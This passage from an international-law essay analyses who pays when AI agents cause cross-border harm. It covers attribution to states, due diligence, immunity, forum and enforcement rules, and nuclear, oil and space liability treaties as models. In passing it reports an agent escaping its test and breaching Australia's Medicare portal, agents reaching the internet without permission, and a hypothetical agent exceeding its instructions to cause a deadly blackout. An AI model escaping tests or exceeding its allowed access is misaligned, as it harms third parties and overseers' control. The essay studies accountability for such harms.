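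- A private body used public powers that the law had given it, as a company does when it runs a prison.
- A private person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- The state later adopted the act as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, held that Iran had done this by endorsing the militants who occupied the American embassy in Tehran.

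Because an AI agent is neither a state organ nor a person in law, the sensible approach is to treat it as equipment of the organ that runs it. If an army's agent shuts down a foreign power station, the shutdown would then count as the army's act.

The army could not avoid responsibility by showing that nobody ordered the shutdown. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) cites the case of two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. By the same reasoning, a state could hardly deny responsibility because its software did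 not follow instructions.

The result may change if a ministry hires a company to run the agent. According to the Commission, a state that gives outsiders lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that those instructions will be carried out unlawfully. But the state is responsible for their actions if it had effective control of the operation, even if they ignored particular instructions. A government could therefore reduce its exposure to liability by outsourcing.

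A state does not control a group or company merely by funding it. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though on a different legal question. Under either test, subsidies or government contracts alone would not make a private AI developer part of the state. Even a state-owned company normally counts as separate from the state.

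An AI agent's actions can be attributed to a state when a ministry or army runs the agent, or when private hackers use it on the state's instructions. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is right for agents that private companies run for their own purposes, but too broad as a general rule. According to a Just Security article on cyber competition, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and automated 80% to 90% of the work. If the group was following the state's instructions, its actions are attributable to the state regardless of the degree of automation, but the instructions are difficult to prove.

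The victim state must also identify an obligation that the act breached. Some obligations depend on intent, but many do not. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that whether an operation is a use of force depends on objective facts, not on the state's intent. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, concludes that a state's autonomous cyber tools can break the law on the use of force if their effects reach another country. An army whose agent attacks the wrong country's power grid therefore cannot easily defend itself by saying the attack was an accident.

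### Failing to stop private harm

Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a state's failure to control them matters more in practice than the state's own acts. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. This duty comes from disputes about smoke, mines and warships.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the early damage, and an arbitral tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed in advance to pay for proven damage, so the tribunal never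 had to decide whether the Canadian government had been careless.

The *Corfu Channel* case depended on what a government knew. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the channel closely, so must have known about the minefield, and had not warned the ships. Albania had to pay about £844,000. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other states".

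Schmid and Erceiş (2023) explain in *The Attribution of Omissions* that the state's own conduct in such a case is its failure to act. A government suing over an AI break-in would have to show that officials or lawmakers in the developer's home state had failed to take measures that international law required, but not that the agent was working for that state. If the state had taken those measures, it would owe nothing, even if the harm happened anyway.

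A gap in its own law is a weak defence for a state. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on preventing transboundary harm, the arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral country's duty to amend inadequate laws. They awarded the United States $15.5 million in 1872. On this reasoning, a government could not defend itself by saying that no statute allowed it to inspect an AI laboratory. The Commission also notes that after the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted responsibility for regulating its industry inadequately.

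States disagree about whether the same duty applies to the use of computers. Japan and the Netherlands have supported it, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show a general obligation of due diligence. UN members have endorsed a set of voluntary norms, which say only that states "should not" knowingly allow such misuse of their territory. Jensen and Watts add that even if the duty exists, it may not require a state to monitor for harm and prevent it in advance.

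An AI agent can enter a system and leave before anyone notices, so a state that has to act only once it knows about a particular intrusion will nearly always be too late. If the state has to prevent intrusions in advance, it needs rules on testing and reporting. Luo (2026) suggests that states could meet their duty partly by regulating cloud companies, which can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. This is practical because there are far fewer large cloud companies than users of AI agents. It would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres, unless the developer had to keep the same records.

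### The Commission's rules for hazardous activities

The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention set out a fuller version of due diligence for lawful but hazardous activities. The state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. It must control the dangerous activities it knows about and look for others. It should require authorisation for such activities and consult the countries at risk, although those countries cannot veto a project.

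The articles cover both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, which fits frontier AI rather well. A risk counts if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the people running the activity did not. The state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the loss if prevention fails. A state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator of the activity strictly liable and requiring insurance or other financial security. If this money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. It should also give foreign victims the same access to its courts and agencies as its own citizens.

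Neither the prevention articles nor the 2006 principles are binding on states by themselves. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the General Assembly only "took note" of the articles in 2001. Parts of the articles do bind states because they reflect customary law, but the principles are mostly recommendations.

Both texts are also limited to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", because the International Law Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and similar policies. According to its commentary, the consequence must arise from the physical nature of the activity "in response to a natural law", as when a reservoir bursts. The Commission deliberately gave the 2006 principles the same scope as the articles.

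An intrusion that only copies data probably falls outside this definition, because it breaks nothing in the victim's country. The harm lies in what the intruder learned and what the investigation cost, although someone could argue that a computer stores data physically. A blackout is a closer case, but it is better seen as covered. The deaths and burnt-out motors are physical. A state might argue that they resulted from an agent's trading decisions and not from any physical property of the software, but the agent set off a physical chain of events and no government policy came in between.

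The customary rule may cover more kinds of harm than the Commission's texts. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, counts non-physical harm as relevant and treats economic harm as an emerging category. A state that has suffered a data intrusion should therefore rely on custom, but it then has to show that the customary duty applies to cyberspace, which is disputed.

### The claim that states must already regulate AI

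Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They describe the probability of extinction as unknown but not zero, and cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, and conclude that states must regulate AI.

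The argument is weakest where it relies on the precautionary principle, because the principle's legal status is disputed. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law. The right to life is better established, since the UN committee that monitors the main civil rights treaty holds that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life. But China has signed that treaty without ratifying it, and the United States denies that it protects people outside American territory. The argument is therefore hardest to apply between these two countries, which matter most for frontier AI.

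Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish what regulation is enough. A government could point to voluntary testing or a reporting law and say it had complied. The duty would also do little to help anyone seeking compensation. Nobody would be left to claim after an extinction, and a country that had suffered a smaller disaster would have to show that the missing regulation would have prevented it.

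A more modest argument is more likely to succeed. The Commission already counts a small probability of disaster as a risk that states must manage. A country that hosts frontier developers can no longer claim not to know that agents have escaped their tests, so it arguably has to take some reasonable measures to stop it happening again. This argument depends on states accepting due diligence as a binding duty for AI, but not on the precautionary principle or a settled view on extinction.

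### Paying without having done wrong

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. For damage in space, the victim must show fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so a government can be liable for damage caused by a private company's rocket. If several states qualify, they are jointly and severally liable. The victim's government can claim through diplomatic channels without first going to the launching state's courts.

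The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, mainly for costs it would not otherwise have incurred. In April 1981 the Soviet Union, without admitting liability, agreed to pay C$3 million, a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

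Canada's losses, like those of most victims of the 2026 intrusions, were mainly the cost of finding out what had happened and cleaning up. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It does not mention clean-up costs, and the settlement did not resolve whether they count as damage.

A similar treaty for AI would make developers' home states pay for disasters abroad. Those states, which gain jobs and taxes from the industry, could no longer leave foreigners to bear its risks, and they would have good reason to require developers to carry insurance. The United States already requires licensed space launch companies to insure against third-party claims.

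However, space launches are rare and visible, and in 1972 states carried out nearly all of them. It would be harder to identify the responsible state for a model trained in one country, running on servers in another and working for a firm in a third. Unless the state could recover the compensation from the developer, taxpayers would subsidise the industry. A treaty limited to catastrophes and to a short list of frontier developers would reduce these problems, but the countries with the most developers would have the least reason to sign it. Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills mostly avoid this difficulty by making private operators pay.

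### What the United States knew about the Medicare breach

OpenAI is a private company that was running its own test, and nothing suggests that the American government asked for it, so the breach was not an act of the United States. There is also no AI equivalent of the Space Liability Convention. Australia could therefore claim only that the United States failed to prevent the breach.

No public evidence shows that any American official knew about the agent when it entered the portal in June. OpenAI recorded the breach only in August. Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its own systems to the FBI before anyone had identified the source, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), but that intrusion took place in July, a month after the agent entered the portal. A court could infer knowledge from the circumstances, as the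 ICJ did against Albania, but Albania was watching the channel, and no American agency is known to have been watching OpenAI's tests.

Australia would have a stronger argument that the United States should have been monitoring AI developers. American lawmakers could have required developers to isolate dangerous tests, keep full records and report escapes immediately. OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, so a reporting rule might have given officials a chance to intervene. It is much less certain that they would have stopped an apparently harmless research task in time.

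Under Australia's official position on cyberspace, a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. This gives little basis for holding the United States responsible, because it was apparently unaware of the break-in, and a break-in by a private company is not in itself a breach of international law.

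The harm may also have been too small to meet the Commission's threshold of "significant" harm, which is lower than "serious" but higher than merely detectable. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. But *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University considered the breach "a significant escalation in seriousness" over earlier incidents.

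A claim against another state would have one advantage for Australia over a negligence claim. A state that breaches an international obligation must compensate the injured state for any damage that can be valued in money, so the cost of the investigation could count even though the loss was purely financial. But Australia appears to have made no claim against the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government had expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

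The United States would find it harder to excuse a similar breach in 2027 because American authorities now know the danger. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Their actions count as those of the United States under international law, so a serious investigation would be evidence of the country's diligence, while dropping the matter without new safeguards would be evidence against it.

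A state with a good claim may still have no practical way to enforce it. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent during the Nicaragua dispute, and it can also veto measures in the UN Security Council. An injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to the other, but a small country will hesitate to do this to a large one. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, wrote in GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* that even where responsibility exists, "there may be nobody we can readily compel". Amigo (2026) finds that Chile has no clear way to hold a foreign laboratory accountable if its agent accidentally harms a vital Chilean operator, and calls the gap both legal and diplomatic.

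### The blackout case

The developer and the trading firm are private, so the blackout is not an act of country A or country B. If B's energy ministry had been running the agent, the blackout would count as B's act. C would still have to identify an obligation that B had breached, most likely the duty to respect C's sovereignty or the duty not to cause C serious harm.

C's claim that A failed to prevent the accident depends on what A knew about the model and what it did to control the risk. If A's regulator had received reports that the model often exceeded its instructions and had done nothing, C would have a good argument that A had not exercised due diligence. But if A had required independent tests and the model had passed them, A would probably owe nothing, even though 120 people died. B would face similar questions about why it let an untested agent trade on its electricity market.

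If A was in breach and its failure caused the blackout, it could owe the full $30 billion, almost three times what the two companies could pay together. But the claim could easily fail on causation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no money because Bosnia had not proved that proper efforts would have averted the killing. A could similarly argue that a better regulator would also have missed the flaw.

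Under a treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention, C would not need to prove that A or B had been careless. It could probably recover the $3 billion for deaths, injuries and damage to homes, along with the cost of damaged business equipment, but it would have to argue that the treaty also covered lost sales. In either kind of claim, the money would go to C's government, and general international law does not clearly oblige that government to pass it on to the families.

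### Immunity in national courts

The families might prefer to sue the responsible government themselves. State immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another state, would often prevent this. Most countries now make an exception for commercial activity. If B's energy ministry was trading electricity on an open market, that would probably count as commercial activity, and a court in C could hear the claim. But B would probably be immune if its army was using the agent to defend a military network.

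Many countries also allow claims for injuries and physical damage within their own territory. Australia's statute covers death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. If an American government agency had run the agent that entered the Medicare portal, this exception would not have helped Services Australia, because copying data causes none of these harms.

Courts have reached different results on hacking by foreign governments. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a claim by an American who alleged that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer in Maryland. The American exception to state immunity requires the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and the people behind the spyware had acted from abroad. In 2022 the High Court in London let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones because he claimed it had injured him in Britain. Under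 the American approach, a government that ran an AI agent from its own territory would usually be immune from claims by people whose computers the agent entered in other countries.

Suing a government in its own courts has different limits. The United States allows many claims for carelessness under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the claimant must identify a negligent or wrongful act by a government employee. An AI agent is not an employee, so the claimant must show that an official carelessly chose, configured or supervised it. The Act does not allow strict liability, and it protects officials' policy judgments, which might include a decision to use AI. It also excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if an official made the careless decision in Washington, so the families in country C could not use it.

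Military use has the most protection from liability. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and American soldiers generally cannot sue their government for service-related injuries. A company that builds military equipment can share some of this protection if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI developer may struggle to qualify because nobody can specify precisely how a trained model will behave.

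Foreign victims of a military AI system fare no better in their own courts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity even for war crimes that German forces committed during the Second World War. Immunity blocks the lawsuit but does not make the conduct lawful, so the victims' government can still bring a claim against the other state. If it doesn't, the victims may have to rely on any voluntary payments the army makes.

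## Cross-border claims and existing liability treaties

State immunity doesn't protect a private developer, so the families in country C can sue it. To recover any money, they need a court that will hear the case, a law that favours them and a way to collect where the developer keeps its assets. To see how the actual rules apply, suppose that country A is the United States and that countries B and C are both EU members.

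### Finding a court

The families would probably prefer a court at home, and they can easily sue the trading firm there. The EU's Brussels I Regulation lets a victim sue a company from another member state either where the harm happened or where the event that caused it happened. The EU's top court established this choice in 1976, after a Dutch nursery sued a French mine for putting salt into the Rhine. Other member states enforce the resulting judgment with very little further procedure, but the firm has only $200 million.

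If the developer is American, C's national law decides whether C's courts can hear the claim. Many European countries accept claims over harm that occurs on their territory, so the families could probably start a case. The developer might stay out of the case, lose by default and contest the judgment when the families tried to collect.

Victims could instead sue where the developer has its assets. A court in an American state can generally hear any claim against a company that is "at home" in that state, which normally means that the company is incorporated or has its headquarters there. American procedure is attractive to victims because they can demand the developer's documents before trial and lawyers will often work for a share of the award.

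The developer would then invoke forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case if a court elsewhere could hear it more conveniently. In 1976 an American-made aircraft crashed in Scotland, killing all six people on board. The Scottish victims' representative sued the manufacturers in the United States, and the Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that the trial judge could dismiss the case even though Scottish law offered no strict liability. The Court also said that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's.

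A dismissal can change what a claim is worth. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, killed thousands of people. India sued the American parent in New York. In 1986 the judge dismissed the case in favor of India's courts, on condition that the company accept their jurisdiction. India claimed about $3 billion there and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Both sides plainly thought the location mattered, though nobody can know what a New York jury would have awarded.

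The blackout families could reasonably argue for keeping the case in an American court, since the engineers and training records would be nearby. The developer would answer that the trading firm, the damaged grid and the injured people were all in Europe.

### Whose law applies

A court in C would choose the law under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which covers most claims outside contract. The court would generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. A negligence claim by the families would therefore come under C's law, unless the case had a manifestly closer connection with another country. If the blackout had spread across ten countries, a court hearing all the claims might have to apply each country's law to the damage there.

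Courts choose the law for defect claims in a different order. They first apply the law of the victim's home country, if the product was on sale there. Otherwise they apply the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, and failing that, the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was on sale there. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the chosen country can have the law of its own home country applied instead.

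These rules suit buyers better than bystanders, who don't acquire the product. If the developer sold its model in B but not in C, the court would probably apply B's law. The families would lose little, because B and C must both follow the EU's product liability directive. But if B were outside the EU, the families might lose the directive's presumptions and disclosure rules.

An American judge would decide which law applies by using the rules of the state where the court sits. California courts compare the interests of the places involved, so a judge there might apply C's law or California's own, including its ban on the autonomy defence. The choice could decide the case if only one of the two required proof of fault.

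### Collecting the money

No treaty obliges American courts to enforce C's judgment. State law governs enforcement, and most states have adopted a version of the same uniform act. Their courts do not usually re-examine the merits, but they refuse to enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or the proceedings were fundamentally unfair.

If the developer had no office in C and sold its model only in B, its best argument is that C's court lacked jurisdiction. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey could not hear a worker's claim against an English company whose machine had injured him there, because the company had not directed its business at the state. An American judge could take the same view of C's court. The developer could then persuade one American judge that the case belonged in C and another that C had no power to decide it. Judges often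 prevent this by dismissing a case only if the defendant consents to the foreign court's jurisdiction, as the Bhopal judge did.

Even with that consent, claimants may be unable to collect. Ecuadorian villagers sued Texaco in New York in 1993 over oil pollution in the Amazon, and Texaco had the case dismissed in favour of Ecuador's courts. An Ecuadorian court later ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay damages eventually set at $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the villagers' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud and bribery, and barred its enforcement in the United States. The fraud makes this case unusual, but a family with an honest judgment would also have to seek enforcement abroad if the defendant had few assets in the family's country.

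Under the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), member states enforce one another's civil judgments without reviewing the merits. HCCH's status table (2025) lists 33 parties, including the EU and Britain. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has done neither.

American ratification might not help the families much. The convention's rule for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the act or omission that directly caused the harm must have happened in the country that gave the judgment. The developer trained the model in A and the firm ran it in B, so a judgment from C would probably not qualify, even though 120 people died there. The families could argue that the agent acted in C by trading on C's market. Their position would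 be stronger if the developer had defended the case in C without contesting jurisdiction, which is a separate basis for enforcement under the convention. Courts may also enforce judgments more generously under their national law. However, the convention lets them refuse to enforce punitive damages, which would include an award under Weil's formula.

Services Australia would face fewer obstacles in a case over the Medicare portal. An Australian court could probably hear the case and apply Australian law, and American courts usually enforce Australian judgments. But Services Australia would still have no good legal claim for its loss. The Hague convention would not help, since Australia is not a party and copied data is not tangible property.

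To win compensation, the families must find a court, have it apply a favourable law, prove their case and collect the money. If each step has a 70% chance of success and the steps are independent, the families have only a 24% chance of being compensated. A claim against a developer with $10 billion is then worth about $2.4 billion on average, before years of legal fees.

### The nuclear conventions

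Governments faced the same problem when they began building reactors whose fallout could cross a border. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to every country. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), dates from 1997 and adds an international fund. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), from the nuclear transport industry's institute, sets out the principles they share:

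- The operator of the nuclear plant is strictly liable. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss.
- Channelling puts all liability on that operator, so victims cannot sue its suppliers.
- The operator must have insurance or other financial security.
- The courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims, and other member states enforce their judgments.
- Courts cannot discriminate between victims by nationality or residence.
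- National law may cap the operator's liability, but not below the treaty's minimum. Germany, Japan and Switzerland have no cap.

With channelling, victims do not have to work out whether the pump manufacturer, the builder or the fuel supplier was to blame. It also appeals to those companies, which can sell parts without fear of lawsuits and need no insurance of their own. Insurers can then put their limited capacity into one policy instead of dozens. America's Price-Anderson Act works similarly.

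The revised Paris Convention and its companion treaty, the Brussels Convention, provide compensation for nuclear accidents in three layers. The operator is liable for at least €700 million, and public funds bring the total to €1.5 billion (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents*, 2021). The state where the plant is located pays for damage between €700 million and €1.2 billion, and the member states jointly pay the remainder (EDF, *Universal Registration Document 2022*).

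Under the CSC, each country must make at least 300 million special drawing rights (about $400 million) available. A special drawing right is an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.35. If that money runs out, all member states contribute to a shared fund, with more than 90% coming from countries that have nuclear power. According to the IAEA, half of this fund goes to victims in any member state and the other half only to those outside the country where the plant is. That is a sensible protection, because a government under pressure at home might otherwise pay its own citizens first. But the fund is small, at about £120 million per accident according to the *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

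The treaties' other weakness is limited membership. The Paris Convention has 16 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, and the Vienna Convention had 48 in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). The CSC has 12. The rules apply only between members of the same treaty or of treaties linked by a further agreement. Other victims face the same problems with courts, laws and enforcement as they would without a treaty. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the conventions then in force, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad whose produce was contaminated by the fallout. Two years later, governments adopted a protocol linking the Paris and Vienna systems. No accident has yet led to large claims from abroad under either system.

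### The oil conventions

Oil spills are far more frequent, so the oil treaties have a longer record of payments. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reproduces the texts. Under the Civil Liability Convention, the registered owner of a tanker is strictly liable for pollution damage, with exceptions for war, extraordinary natural events and sabotage by outsiders. Victims can sue the crew, pilot, charterer or salvors only if the party being sued caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. The owner can limit its liability to an amount that rises with the size of the ship, up to about 90 million SDRs ($120 million), unless the owner itself acted deliberately or recklessly.

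Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. They sue in the country where the damage occurred. Other member states must recognise the judgment unless the claimant obtained it by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

If the owner's money is not enough, an international fund pays. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance it through a levy, so the industry that benefits from the trade pays instead of taxpayers. The shipowner and the fund together pay up to 203 million SDRs (about $270 million) per spill. States can join a supplementary fund that raises the total to 750 million SDRs (about $1 billion). IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the main fund and 34 of the supplementary one. The United States is only an observer, and China has joined only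 for Hong Kong.

The fund's usefulness is clearest when no defendant can be found. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled more than 4,600 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it. Angola detained a tug connected with the barge, but the tug escaped. Under ordinary liability law, the victims would have had nobody to sue. By the end of 2025 they had claimed $48.5 million, and the fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars ($6.5 million). That is only about 13% of the amount claimed, although the fund was still assessing claims.

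### Air accidents

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs injuries to passengers on international flights. An airline must pay proven losses of up to 151,880 SDRs (about $205,000) per passenger, and the passenger does not have to prove fault. Above that amount, the airline is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was wholly to blame. Airlines must have insurance, and passengers can often sue in the country where they live. About 140 parties have joined, including the United States and China.

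Unlike airline passengers, who are customers, the families in C are strangers to the developer. A separate 1952 treaty covers people on the ground who are injured by a falling aircraft. Only about 50 states joined it, and the United States never did. Airlines and their governments had a commercial reason to settle the rules for passengers, but much less reason to agree on rules for strangers.

### Which company a treaty should name

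In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran considers whether four features of existing liability systems could work for AI: strict liability, channelling of liability, compensation funds and international sharing of risk. Tran does not propose a treaty, because political rivalry and unequal resources make agreement difficult.

Channelling is the hardest feature to transfer. A nuclear plant's operator is a large company that can be clearly identified from its licence. Tran points out that in AI, the company nearest the victim may be a start-up in a poor country that has adapted someone else's model. One company may train a model, another retrain it for finance and a third build it into a trading agent. Tran considers it almost infeasible to choose which of them should be liable.

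That seems too pessimistic. The oil treaties hold the registered owner liable, regardless of who contributed most to a spill, because the owner is easy to look up. An AI treaty could similarly require one company to register as responsible for each model used in dangerous work and to show that it can pay. The original developer would usually be the best choice, since the firm that runs the agent may have as little money as the one in the blackout case. A company that substantially retrained the model could take over the registration, but only with equally good financial cover.

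When governments were drafting the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria raised a different objection, that a careless supplier would escape liability if the operator bore all of it. The oil treaties partly address this by letting the owner recover money from others after the victims have been compensated. An AI treaty should also allow such recovery. Otherwise, an electricity trader could switch off every safeguard without paying for the resulting harm.

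### Copies and places

Nuclear liability treaties give jurisdiction to the country where the accident happened, which is normally easy to identify because a reactor stays in one place. A trading agent may run on servers in one country, under instructions from another, and cause damage in a third. The nuclear rule could then send victims to a court in either of the first two countries. The oil convention's rule fits AI much better because it gives jurisdiction to the country that suffers the damage. If an accident damaged 40 countries, one court would still have to divide any capped sum among all the victims, and the oil convention provides for this too.

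A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. The original Vienna Convention kept operators liable for stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. A similar rule could cover stolen model weights, but unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model can run on thousands of computers at once, and insurers would find that risk hard to price. A fund like the one that paid for the *Gulfstream* oil spill could compensate the victims of an untraceable copy. They would still have to show that an AI agent caused the damage, which is harder than identifying oil on a beach.

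Fixed limits would also go out of date quickly. The oil treaties allow member states to raise their limits by a two-thirds vote in a committee, and the increase takes effect three years later unless a quarter of the members object. The CSC takes much longer to amend. In January 2026 its members agreed to excuse countries without reactors from paying into the fund. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), this would cost the fund only about £4,000 per accident, yet the change cannot take effect until all 12 members have ratified it. An AI treaty would need an amendment procedure at least as quick as that of the oil treaties.

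### Losses without physical damage

Most victims of the 2026 intrusions lost staff time and money, not property. A convention can cover such losses if it defines damage broadly enough, as the oil treaties do. The fund compensates fishing communities and tourism businesses for lost income, and the oil convention covers the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or reduce damage after an incident.

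A similar definition for AI would help Services Australia. If a treaty counted unauthorised access to a computer system as damage, the costs of investigating the breach and closing the portal could qualify as costs of a reasonable response. The full cost of replacing an old website with a better one probably would not. The drafters would have to exclude trivial intrusions, or the fund's staff would spend their time on thousands of small claims.

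### Rivalry between the main producers

Tran expects competition between the United States and China to obstruct any agreement. Each may suspect that the other will hide accidents or underreport its risks, and each may prefer to let foreigners bear the losses caused by its pursuit of a lead in AGI. Smaller countries may also refuse to pay for accidents caused by industries they do not have, as some did in the nuclear negotiations.

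The approach used in the oil treaties could partly solve this problem. Those treaties work without the United States because member states require proof of insurance from any large tanker entering their ports, whatever flag it flies. Countries could likewise bar businesses from using a powerful AI agent unless its developer had insurance that victims could claim on directly. Victims could then collect without going to an American or Chinese court. The levy could fall on large business users in the member states, as it does on companies that receive oil. This approach would not help with an agent that escaped from a test in a country outside the treaty, as OpenAI's did, and a country with a small market would have little power to insist on insurance.

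Countries that export a technology may also join a liability treaty if it protects their exporters. The United States belongs to the CSC, which shields American suppliers from claims after an accident in another member state. Poland now wants to join partly because an American consortium is to build its first nuclear plant, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026). An AI developer facing lawsuits in dozens of countries might welcome one set of rules, but it would probably ask for a low cap on its liability in return for its support.

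### The blackout case under a nuclear-style treaty

Suppose A, B and C had all joined an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear conventions. If the treaty channelled liability to the operator, as those conventions do, the trading firm would be liable and the developer would owe the victims nothing. The firm would have needed about $800 million of insurance to meet the Paris Convention's minimum, four times its assets, and might well have decided not to run the agent. But if it had found an insurer and run the agent, channelling would have prevented the victims from claiming any of the developer's $10 billion.

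The table instead assumes that the treaty names the developer, and converts the current limits at about $1.15 to the euro, $1.33 to the pound and $1.35 to the SDR.

| Limits copied from | Developer or its insurer | Top-up | Total | Share of the $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | 2% |
| Oil conventions, with the supplementary fund | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | 3% |
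| Paris and Brussels conventions | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 6% |
| Paris and Brussels, with no cap for the developer | $10 billion | $0.9 billion | $10.9 billion | 36% |

The capped versions are more fairly compared with the $2.4 billion that the families' uncertain lawsuit is worth on average than with the $10 billion that the developer could pay. A treaty with the Paris and Brussels limits would provide $1.7 billion, which is still less than the lawsuit's average value. The treaty would pay more on average only if the families' chance of collecting the $10 billion were below about 17%, though many families would accept a smaller sum to avoid ten years in court.

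The last row is much better, almost entirely because of strict liability, a court in C whose judgment A must enforce, and the absence of a cap. The public top-up adds little. Governments could agree on those rules without creating a fund, which would avoid Tran's main worry about public compensation for AI, that taxpayers would be underwriting a profitable private industry.

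## An agency that certifies national liability laws

A treaty on AI liability would help the victims of a blackout only if the countries that joined it changed their own laws and applied them. An international AGI agency could check whether they had done both. This idea comes from a survey in which liability was a minor item.

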